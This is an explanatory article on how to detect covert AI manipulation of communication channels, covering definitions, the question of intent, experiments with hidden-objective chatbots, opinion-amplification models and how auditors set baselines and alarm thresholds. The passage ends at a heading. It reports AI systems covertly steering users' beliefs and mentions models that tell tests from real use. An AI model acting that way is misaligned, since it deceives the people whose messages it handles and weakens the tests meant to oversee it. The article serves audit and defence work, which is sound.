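# How to detect covert AI manipulation of the channels people use to communicate

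## What counts as covert manipulation of a communication channel

A communication channel is any system through which people exchange messages, such as email, chat, a social feed, a video platform or a translation service. In many of these channels, AI systems now suggest what to write, decide what arrives and in what order, and translate or summarise what has arrived. Whoever controls such a system could use it to skew what people tell each other, and the people in the conversation would struggle to notice because each sees only their own screen. Detecting this kind of manipulation relies mostly on measurement, which first requires a clear definition of what counts.

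An AI system can act on a channel at four points:

- It can compose messages. An email program offers "Sounds great, see you then!" as a one-tap answer to an invitation, and the user taps it.
- It can carry them, which includes delivering, filtering and ranking. A spam filter drops a letter from a tenants' association into the junk folder.
- It can interpret them. A phone shows a one-line summary of sixty unread messages in a family chat, and the reader acts on the summary without opening the chat.
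- It can take part while posing as a person. An account with a name and a holiday photo argues about parking in a neighbourhood forum, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes every post.

AI mediation means an AI system composing, altering, selecting or interpreting messages that pass between people. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) applies it to systems that help produce or transform human messages, with suggested email replies as an early example. Ranking and summarising belong in the wider sense because hiding a message or replacing it with a paraphrase changes what the recipient reads, just as rewriting it does. The fake forum member fits the definition awkwardly because it isn't a person, but it belongs on the list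 because the other members believe it is.

### Shaping and covert manipulation

Shaping is any systematic effect of an AI system on how people communicate, whether or not it is intended, hidden or harmful. Covert manipulation is shaping that pushes communication in a particular direction and is hidden from the people affected.

A meeting summary tool that halves the length of everything affects what colleagues know about each other's views, but it favours nobody. If the tool drops objections to a proposal more often than it drops support, it favours the proposal, and this is covert manipulation if the colleagues don't know about it. A summary openly headed "the case for the proposal" would be just as one-sided, but it wouldn't be covert, because readers could tell from the heading.

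*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls an influence hidden when people aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if they tried to work out what was moving them. A user's inattention is therefore not enough to make an influence hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat covertness as a matter of degree and point out that people may be ignorant of several different things: how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is running at all. They don't think it is clear which of these should count. In a communication channel, it usually matters most whether people know the direction of the influence. Someone who switches on reply suggestions knows that an AI writes them but may have no idea that they lean toward giving in, and an "AI-generated" label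 doesn't disclose this.

The definition leaves out harm because calling a shift harmful requires a view about where people ought to have ended up. Carroll and colleagues show how quickly that becomes political. Without a recommender system (the software that picks what a feed shows), users might have drifted left, right or further apart, and someone would have to decide whether that drift is the healthy state to compare against. An auditor can measure a shift without making that decision. Susser and colleagues think even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own choices, although they allow that a large enough benefit might outweigh it.

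Intent does not appear either, and that omission is more controversial.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Susser and colleagues think manipulation has to be hidden from its target. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This distinguishes it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options.

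The intent condition causes few problems when the manipulator is a person with a plan, but it is hard to apply to a ranking algorithm. Suppose an algorithm trained on clicks shows users more posts that make them angry at their neighbours, because those posts keep them scrolling, though no engineer wanted this. If manipulation strictly requires intent, this isn't manipulation, even though it changes users' conversations just as a deliberate plan would have. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view Carroll and colleagues discuss, requires only that a manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about the means. That would plausibly cover a company that wants engagement and never checks how its algorithm produces it.

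Carroll and colleagues focus instead on the AI system itself, setting aside cases where the designers mean to manipulate. They describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm). Their definition of intent makes no claim about machine minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They then discuss ways to test for this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version says, roughly, that a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and rated the action at least as good as every alternative by its own world model and utility function. This is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can read either of those off it directly. A test built on work by Kenton and colleagues uses behaviour instead. Researchers change how the system's actions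 affect the world and watch whether it adapts. If it keeps adjusting in ways that preserve its influence over a person, it becomes more plausible to describe it as planning.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in the definition and leaving it out. A definition that leaves it out is too broad. Learning systems often try actions more or less at random to see what earns reward, and one such trial might be covert and harmful, and even benefit the system, without being part of any pattern. But there is no agreed measure or threshold for intent, so a definition that includes it is hard to apply.

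Detecting covert manipulation does not require establishing anyone's intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the European Union's AI law should define manipulation, explains that the intent condition is meant to separate systems that manipulate by chance from systems whose behaviour shows a systematic pattern. An auditor can look for that pattern directly by repeating the test. Shaping is systematic by definition, so the definition already excludes one-off accidents.

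Under this definition, a translation model that softens criticism of one political party counts as covert manipulation even if its makers don't know it does so. "Manipulation" is a harsh word for an accident, and laws differ on whether it requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. But accidental and deliberate changes look the same to the people whose messages were altered. Intent matters afterwards, when someone has to decide who is responsible and how to fix the problem, and tracing the source takes a different kind of evidence.

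### Where the steering could come from

The steering could come from the AI system's operator, an outsider who exploits the channel, or a model pursuing an aim of its own. It could also be a by-product of training or engagement optimisation. The evidence is much stronger for some of these sources than for others.

Operators do steer people through their own software. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber, instead of asking drivers to work longer, reminded those who tried to leave the app how close they were to an earnings goal. Drivers could see that message, so it is a weak example of covert manipulation. Hidden steering has been produced in experiments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful objective they didn't know about. Some of them also saw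 live disclosures of the model's tactics and incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the objective than those of people who saw none. The researchers took the operator's role and supplied the objective themselves. The experiment shows that a model can covertly steer people in one-on-one advice sessions, but it did not study a live channel between people.

Outsiders have clearly tried to manipulate people through communication channels, but evidence of an attempt does not show how many people it influenced. Susser and colleagues recount the accusation that the firm Cambridge Analytica profiled voters in several countries and used social media advertisements to target their psychological weaknesses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic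 data on how common it is remain limited.

By-products are the hardest of the four to classify. Carroll and colleagues borrow a simple model of a feed. At step $x$ the user is in some state $s_x$ (their tastes, beliefs and mood), the system shows posts $a_x$, and it collects a reward $r_x$, such as a click. If the system maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, a post can increase that sum by getting a click now or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to get later. The second effect depends on the user's future states $s_{x+k}$, so the system has an incentive to alter them, though it may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or training. Language models have a similar problem because developers often train them on human approval of their answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may win approval for wrong answers.

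This has probably happened to some extent in real channels. Recommender companies have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower, as one would expect if their algorithms had learned to favour such posts. Carroll and colleagues count this as some evidence of learned manipulation, but concede that network effects, or supply and demand for such posts, could explain at least part of it.

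A model that steers a live channel toward a goal nobody gave it remains hypothetical. The experiments with hidden objectives don't test this directly, because the researchers chose the objectives. Carroll and colleagues give the board game Diplomacy as a setting where a system could come to manipulate other players because doing so helps it win. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no such behavior is less reassuring than it would once have been.

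### Shaping that does some good

Shaping is not bad in itself, and in an experiment by Huq and colleagues it seems to have helped. They put 711 people in the United States into 80 online sessions, where small groups discussed a divisive political topic for four rounds of three minutes. After each round, participants could stay, switch groups or start a new one. Some sessions had no assistance. In others, a language model, GPT-4o, suggested messages in one of two ways. For "individual" assistance, the researchers told the model to reinforce the participant's own stance, even if it was divisive. For "relational" assistance, the model also took in the views of the rest of the group, and the researchers told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with what the participant thought.

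The measure of segregation was the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under relational assistance, it fell by 0.135 on average, a significant decline relative to sessions without AI. Under individual assistance, it did not change detectably, but the distance between the opinions of different groups grew faster than it did without AI. In a supplementary condition run in 2026, participants saw the relational advice as a written instruction on screen and got no suggested messages, and segregation stayed about the same. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the mixing came almost entirely from who talked to whom.

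The participants were strangers who talked for twelve minutes. Huq and colleagues think the result occurred because friendlier conversation keeps mixed groups together, but they did not isolate that step experimentally. They also warn that less segregation isn't always better, for instance when staying in contact exposes someone to harassment.

Still, the relational tool steered people toward conciliation, and its prompt differed from the divisive tool's by only a few lines. Participants saw the suggested sentences but not the instruction to seek common ground, which went to the model. If a messaging company used the same prompt on its customers' conversations without telling them, that would meet the definition of covert manipulation, even though many of them might welcome the result. Telling them would take it outside the definition.

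### Three findings to establish separately

A detector of covert manipulation has three things to establish:

1. The channel was altered. What people sent, received or saw differs from what it would have been without the AI system, or without the change under study.
2. The alteration affected people. They wrote, believed or chose their company differently, compared with a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system's influence.
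3. It was directed and hidden. The changes lean the same way across many cases, and the people affected don't know this and couldn't easily find out.

Each of these criteria needs to be checked separately. If nobody reads a meeting summary that quietly drops objections, the summary meets the first and third criteria but not the second. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after conversations with an AI assistant, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive. The scores that four existing automated frameworks for detecting manipulation and persuasion gave these conversations did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and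 how people's beliefs and behaviour compare with those of a control group who only read information cards.

An alteration can also affect people whose own messages it didn't change. In their experiment, Huq and colleagues found no detectable relation between how much a participant used the AI suggestions and how the range of opinion around them changed. Someone who ignored every suggestion was still in a group with people who used them. An auditor who compared users of the feature with non-users in the same groups could find no difference and wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

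Showing that influence was hidden also doesn't show how much damage it did. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. Influence does seem to have a larger effect when it is hidden, since Smith and colleagues measured a 78% drop once people saw what the model was doing. But their disclosures also explained the tactics and the possible harms, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from simply knowing about the influence.

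## Why manipulation can go unnoticed until it is entrenched

In ordinary use, people seldom keep the original messages or a record of how they communicated before an AI system entered the channel. Without that evidence, they may be slow to detect that the system is skewing what they communicate. The delay does the most harm if the influence becomes entrenched, meaning that it persists, or is hard to undo, even after someone finds or removes its source.

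### Five reasons for late detection

Each message usually changes only slightly. A writing assistant turns "I have doubts about the new bus route" into "I have a few questions about the new bus route", and the user finds it smoother and sends it. Some edits are cruder and reverse the user's position, but Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, think people are unlikely to share a version that contradicts what they meant. If that's right, the edits that reach readers are mostly subtle ones.

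Personalisation also leaves users with no common version to compare. Everyone who bought a newspaper could check the same page, but two members of a sports club may each get a different AI summary of the club's chat. The difference may be innocent, because the tool may tailor its output to the reader and language models often answer the same request differently each time. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a copy of X's "Explain this post" feature, which adds AI-written context to a post, they ran every post five times because of this randomness. A bias that is the same for everyone can be just as hard to see, because there is no unaffected group to compare with. Such a bias is also quite plausible because, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers mostly train language models on the preferences of all their users together.

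People communicating through a channel can't see how the exchange would have gone without the AI. The recipient of an edited message doesn't see the draft. The author may have seen both versions but can't know what replies the draft would have received. If a filter drops a message, the intended reader has nothing to be suspicious of. The platform's operator could compare users who have the AI feature with users who don't, but outsiders usually can't, and an operator responsible for the manipulation has little reason to publish the result. Asking users is a poor substitute because people often don't notice that an AI has influenced them.

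A fourth problem is a baseline that includes the AI's influence. If nobody recorded how people used the channel before the AI arrived, the first measurement already includes its effects, so they look normal. Continually updating the baseline causes the same problem when changes are slow, because comparing this month with last month shows only one month of drift, however much the channel has changed in total.

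Finally, warnings may have to travel through the affected channel. Suppose tenants discover that their messaging app's summaries play down complaints about the landlord. The obvious way to tell the other tenants is through the same app, where the same tool will summarise the warning. Warnings can be suppressed without deliberate censorship, since a ranking algorithm that favours cheerful posts would also demote a post complaining about the ranking. The problem is much less serious for people who have other ways to communicate, such as phone calls or a note in the stairwell.

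### How a small bias grows in a network

A small bias in an edited message can affect more than the person who reads it, because that person goes on to write messages of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this mathematically. They started from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990, which other researchers have since checked against experiments and real-world data. They then put an AI system between the people in the model.

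Each person $i$ has an opinion on one issue, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They start with an innate opinion $x_i(0)$. In each round $t$, they see what the people around them are expressing and update their own opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i) \sum_j W_{ij} \, y_j(t)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is person $i$'s stubbornness, the weight between 0 and 1 that they keep on their innate opinion. $W_{ij}$ is how much person $j$ influences person $i$ relative to everyone else, and these weights add up to 1 for each person $i$. $y_j(t)$ is the opinion that others perceive in $j$'s messages, which is $j$'s real opinion $x_j(t)$ without AI and $f(x_j(t))$ with it, where $f$ stands for whatever the AI does to the message. The same $f$ can represent a tool that rewrites a post before its author publishes it or one that explains the post to a reader.

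To get exact results, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the AI pulls every opinion a fixed fraction of the way toward some point $\nu$:

$$f(x) = m x + (1-m)\nu$$

The number $m$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains. The neutral point $\nu$ is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.7$, the AI changes a post expressing an opinion of 0.5 to one expressing 0.52.

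Putting this $f$ into the update rule splits it into three parts:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\, m \sum_j W_{ij} \, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)(1-m)\,\nu$$

The first part is the innate opinion and the second is the influence of real neighbours. The third is the AI's influence, which stays the same in every round, whatever anyone writes. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone, holds the opinion $\nu$ and never changes it. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $m = 0.9$, a person's next opinion is weighted 20% to their innate opinion, 72% to their neighbours and 8% to the AI.

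These weights explain why the network can amplify the bias. The 72% passes along neighbours' opinions, which in the long run come from either innate opinions or the AI. The average therefore settles at a mix of those two in the ratio 20 to 8. This is two-sevenths of the distance from the average innate opinion to $\nu$, whereas a single edit covers only one-tenth of that distance.

### A worked example

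Tsirtsis and colleagues define the one-off bias as the average change the AI would make if it transformed everyone's innate opinion once and nobody influenced anybody else. In the linear model this is $B = (1-m)(\nu - \bar{x}(0))$, where $\bar{x}(0)$ is the average innate opinion. They prove that, compared with a network without AI, the average opinion eventually shifts by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times B$$

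The fraction is the amplification factor. The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that every message passes through the same unchanging AI. It also requires the influence each person exerts on others to add up to 1, just as the influence they receive does. This holds, for instance, in a network where friends influence each other equally, but not where a few celebrities influence everyone.

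If a population's average innate opinion is 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.2$, $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.7$, the one-off bias is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The amplification factor is $0.8 / 0.28$, or about 2.86, so the eventual shift is about 0.057. Each round multiplies the remaining shift by $m(1-\lambda) = 0.72$. After three rounds, $0.72^3$ or about 37% of the shift remains, so about 63% is complete.

| Round | Average opinion | Share of the final shift completed | Average bias if an auditor tests that round's drafts |
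|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 28% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 48% | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 63% | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 81% | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 96% | 0.014 |
| Long run | 0.557 | 100% | 0.014 |

The time this leaves a monitor depends on the length of a round, which the model doesn't specify. If a round takes a day, as it might in a busy group chat, a monitor who checks once a week would first look after seven rounds, when the shift is about 90% complete. The same monitor would have plenty of time if people took a month to read, reflect and post again.

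The example also shows how a baseline can include the AI's earlier influence. A monitor who starts recording in round three treats 0.536 as normal, so they can observe the remaining movement of 0.021 but miss the 0.036 that came before. An auditor who tests the tool on current drafts will see the measured bias fall by more than a quarter (last column) even though the AI hasn't changed, because the drafts have moved closer to the AI's neutral point. Reusing a fixed set of old test messages would avoid this.

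The network amplifies a bias only if $m(1-\lambda) > \lambda$, which for $m = 0.9$ means stubbornness below about 0.47. In a more stubborn population, the network shrinks the bias. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the same one-off bias of 0.02 ends up as a shift of 0.0125. Whether the bias grows or shrinks therefore depends heavily on how readily people change their minds, which is hard to measure and probably varies a lot between topics.

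### Simulations on real networks

Real networks violate the assumptions behind the formula, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations. Their main network was a sample of Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the straight line with curves fitted to the actual edits of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google that tends to push posts on contested topics in one direction. A fixed fraction of users sent all their posts through the AI, and the rest never used it.

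Each simulated user had a stubbornness close to a chosen average and an innate opinion around either 0.25 or 0.75. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and was repeated with 20 random seeds. On abortion, the simulated population initially leaned slightly against. Without AI, the average stayed there. As the share of AI users grew, the average moved toward "in favour", the direction in which Gemma edits posts on that topic. Across topics, a larger editing bias went with a larger long-run shift.

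The abortion shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one. Manipulation is harder to detect in this case, because people might expect the majority in a closely divided public to change without any interference. Samples of Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The average opinion settled in all three networks, but some individuals' opinions kept changing in the Twitter and Google Plus samples. Anyone following a few such users would see their opinions fluctuate and might miss the lasting shift in the average. The researchers also tested a version in which people with stronger opinions were less likely to use the AI, and the average moved even further in the AI's direction.

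The current version of the paper reports that the long-run shift reached up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias when 60% of users had adopted the AI. This maximum comes from a population whose characteristics the researchers chose. The linear formula can reach 8.9 only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give at least roughly nine times as much weight to what they read as to their own starting view.

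Press reports in July 2026 gave the figure as 9.2. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don’t always preserve meaning*, correctly limited it to some scenarios, but Ara's *How does AI manipulate us* (2026) presented it as the general outcome. Both articles describe tests of four language models, while the current paper covers nine, so they were probably based on an earlier version. The Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the researchers work, didn't give a multiplier in its announcement.

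None of these simulations tested whether real people change their opinions. Real language models made the edits, but classifiers scored the opinions in them, and the update rule determined how simulated users responded. The simulations assume that AI users accept every edit and that readers take the edited text at face value, though some readers would discount posts that sound AI-written. They also leave out news events and traditional media, which could easily outweigh a shift of a few hundredths. But they ignore the possibility that an edit changes its own author's mind, so they could overstate or understate the effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that connecting the model to real-world effects would take a large user study on an actual platform.

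### Whether the influence outlasts its source

The shift is not permanent in this model. People's innate opinions never change, so if someone switches off the AI, the average drifts all the way back to where it would have been. In the worked example, the remaining shift shrinks by 20% each round, so about half is left after three rounds and about a tenth after ten. This recovery is slower than the rise. For the influence to become entrenched, something not included in the model has to hold it in place.

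Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop between language models and their users. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, and people pick up some of their beliefs from the models. Developers then train the next model on writing and preferences that the last one has already influenced. People's views and the models' output are each treated as independent evidence, even though each partly repeats the other.

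In their formal version, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People don't realise that the broadcast already contains their earlier belief, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

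The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. In Qiu and colleagues' model, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives the AI's (neither is related to stubbornness in the earlier model). If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a false value, because a person's own evidence grows by a constant amount each round while the echo multiplies, so the echo outweighs anything they could still observe.

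With 100 people and one AI, the condition is met if both trust weights exceed 0.1, which seems easy. But Qiu and colleagues caution that very large groups don't meet it automatically, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, work against entrenchment.

Their model contains no manipulator, and the false value comes from chance errors that the loop amplifies. Someone could presumably exploit the same loop by skewing the AI's answers early on. An auditor who relied on asking users would have difficulty detecting this, because the users would sincerely agree with each other and grow increasingly confident.

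Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop using language models in place of people. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano took starting beliefs on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the group's beliefs. On every topic, the group's beliefs ended up concentrated near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce convergence in principle, but the researchers told the agents to consult the authority, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence.

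The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study.

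This fits the hypothesis, but there are good reasons for doubt. Over the whole year, the diversity of ideas on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active individuals, diversity fell after updates in all six versions of the analysis, but the drop was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also don't show that beliefs have become impossible to dislodge, and people may behave differently when writing to a chatbot than when writing to each other.

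People's dependence on a channel could entrench an influence even if it doesn't permanently change anyone's beliefs. For example, a parents' group might have used one app for years and keep its contacts, photos and event plans there. If the parents learned that the app's AI was slanting their messages, any parent who left alone would lose touch with the others. They would have to move together, and would probably have to organise the move in the app, so the slant could continue for months after everyone knew about it.

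This argument is plausible, but neither Tsirtsis and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues model it, and its strength depends on what alternatives people have to the channel. Parents who have each other's phone numbers could move to another channel in an afternoon. A platform can also often remove the AI feature and keep the channel. LinkedIn dropped its tool for improving posts in 2026, after more than two years of use, and people can still write to each other there.

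Some AI influences seem to fade. The word "delve" spread after the release of ChatGPT and later became less common. In an experiment on X, however, effects of the ranked feed persisted after users switched it off, possibly because the feed had changed which accounts they followed and they kept following them. If so, removing the AI may be enough to undo its influence when it has only changed how people phrase things, but not when it has also changed whom they listen to.

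## Setting a baseline and an alarm threshold before testing

As the earlier worked example showed, an auditor who starts recording too late misses part of the shift. One who waits to see the data before deciding what would be suspicious will probably find something, because any large collection of messages contains oddities. Preventing both mistakes takes five steps before any testing begins:

1. List every point where AI touches the channel.
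2. State the suspected manipulation as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.
3. Choose the indicators that would show it.
4. Preserve a baseline, meaning a record of how the channel and its users behaved before the AI system, or the change under study, arrived.
5. Fix the rule for raising an alarm, in writing.

### Listing the AI and predicting its effect

One way to make the list is to follow a message from its first draft to the reply. Suppose tenants across a city use a messaging app that is about to add an AI tool for rewriting whole drafts. Their phones' keyboards already suggest words. A spam filter may block the message, and a ranking algorithm sets how high it appears. The reader may see a translation or summary and tap a suggested reply. Some tenants also paste drafts into a separate chatbot, which leaves no trace in the app's records.

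For each of these features, the auditor notes who runs it, which users have it, whether it is on by default and when each version started. The auditor also lists the instructions that an operator gives a language model. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias in X's "Explain this post" feature to one of the four guidelines in its prompt, so editing a single guideline can change which side a feature favours.

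The claim "The AI is making tenants meeker" is too vague to test without a specific prediction, such as that in the six months after launch, the share of messages about landlords that contain a complaint will fall by at least two percentage points more than the share for messages about buses. Messages about buses serve as a comparison because a tool that makes everyone politer would reduce complaints about both, which wouldn't be a directional bias.

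This indicator can't show whether the tool is rewriting complaints or tenants have stopped complaining, so the auditor needs one indicator for how the tool changes drafts and another for what tenants write without it. It also helps to track something the AI shouldn't affect, such as the number of messages about lost keys. If that number changes too, the cause may be the season or a change in how the auditor counts.

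Errors in counting can look like real differences between groups. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested several AI-text detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. One, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English. An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that Spanish-speaking tenants rarely use AI because the program missed AI-written Spanish. If a classifier labels the complaints, the auditor should use the same version throughout and check its labels against human labels in each group.

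Where privacy allows, the auditor should save the messages as well as their scores, so that a better classifier can later rescore both periods. The baseline must also be long enough to show how much each indicator normally varies. Twelve weekly readings give the standard deviation (SD, the typical spread around the average) only to within about 20%. If the estimate is 20% too low, an alarm set at three estimated SDs is only 2.4 true SDs from the average, and false alarms become about six times as common. A year of weekly readings halves the uncertainty and covers every season.

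### Four sources of a baseline

**Archives from before deployment** are often the only baseline available to an outsider. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that the share containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. They used the early pages to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing, since almost everything flagged in those years had to be a mistake. Without such corrections, the estimated AI share before 2022 was substantially higher.

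An archive is contaminated if it includes material from after the AI arrived, and the safe cut-off date varies by source. By August 2026, AI text was on 27.5% of pages from the web's least connected sites but only 11.6% of those from its most central ones. 404 Media reported that Robyn Speer, the creator of wordfreq, stopped updating its record of word use in more than 40 languages because AI spam had made the web useless for the purpose. Collecting text has also become harder, according to Speer's notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. People are now defensive about anyone collecting their text, since the collector is probably training an AI. Even a clean archive goes out of date. If rents have risen since it ended, tenants might complain more for reasons unrelated to the app.

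A **holdout group** is a set of users randomly kept off an AI feature. Outside events affect both these users and those with the feature, so comparing the two groups controls for those events. When Twitter introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of everyone else and described two ways the experiment had become contaminated. People in the holdout still saw posts shared by users with personalised feeds. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its algorithm, so the treatment kept changing in response to the experiment.

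Huszár and colleagues expected the first problem to shrink the differences, but they still found significant ones. For opinions, though, a random holdout could fail completely, because people in it would still read AI-edited messages from everyone else and their opinions could drift just as far. Holding out whole communities reduces this problem if people mostly talk within their own community.

**A staggered rollout** gives some users the feature earlier than others, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The comparison is unreliable if the company starts with its most enthusiastic users, and it disappears once everyone has the feature. A less obvious mistake is to use early recipients as the baseline for later ones. Suppose the feature reduces complaints by one point a month. If the north of the city got it in March and the south gets it in June, complaints will fall by one point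 in both areas in June, and comparing them will suggest that the feature has no effect. The south should be compared only with areas that don't have the feature yet.

**A similar channel without the AI feature** is a baseline that outsiders can use, but its users may still post text written with AI. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated, compared with roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, so the choice of channel makes a large difference. AI can also influence people who write every word themselves. Huq and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI's effects on language and attention carry over into later conversations between humans. Combining several channels into a synthetic control, a weighted mix that tracked the affected channel before the change, can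 improve the match but doesn't remove AI influence that all the channels share.

A random holdout is the best of these for measuring what people are shown, and held-out communities are better for measuring what they come to think. Both usually require the operator's cooperation. An outsider can combine an archive, which may be free of AI text but doesn't reflect recent events, with a comparison channel that reflects those events but may contain AI text.

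### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

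Here $d$ is the standardised difference, the difference between the averages divided by the SD across individuals. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a $d$ of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a $d$ of 0.05 takes about 6,280, because halving $d$ quadruples the required sample.

In the earlier worked example, AI edits moved the average opinion by 0.016 in the first round and eventually by 0.057. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 0.27, as they would with two equal camps like those in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, detecting the final shift takes about 350 people per group, and detecting the first-round shift takes about 4,450. These figures assume an unaffected comparison group and error-free measurement, so a real survey would need more people.

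Holding out whole communities also raises the required sample size, because members of a community resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by $1 + (c-1)r$, where $c$ is the size of each community and $r$ is the correlation between its members. With chats of 50 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the sample has to nearly double, from 1,570 to about 3,110.

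A small test can miss manipulation of a channel. A test with 1,570 people per group would miss a real difference of 0.05 about 71% of the time. Before accepting an operator's report of no effect, a reader should ask how small an effect the test could have detected.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to every check, so a single indicator checked weekly has about a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. If an auditor checks 200 independent indicators every week and nothing has changed, about ten will raise a false alarm each week, or about 520 a year. If the indicators are correlated, the average is the same but the false alarms come in bursts, since one news story can move dozens of indicators together.

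The simplest solution is to divide the 5% by 200 and require each indicator to pass a threshold of 0.025%. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%. But each group then needs about 4,060 people, instead of 1,570, to detect a difference of 0.1 with 80% power.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, which is more useful to someone who can investigate a handful of alarms and tolerate an occasional mistake. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, describe the standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. Each indicator gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The auditor sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

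$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{N}\, q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated false proportion. The auditor then flags that indicator and all those with smaller p-values.

With 200 indicators and $q$ at 5%, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001, 0.00125 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0011 and 0.0012, and all the rest exceed their limits. The fourth exceeds its limit, but the procedure still flags all five because the fifth is within its limit. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false. But if the indicators are independent, such weeks will have one or more alarms only about one time in twenty.

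### Accumulating evidence of a slow drift

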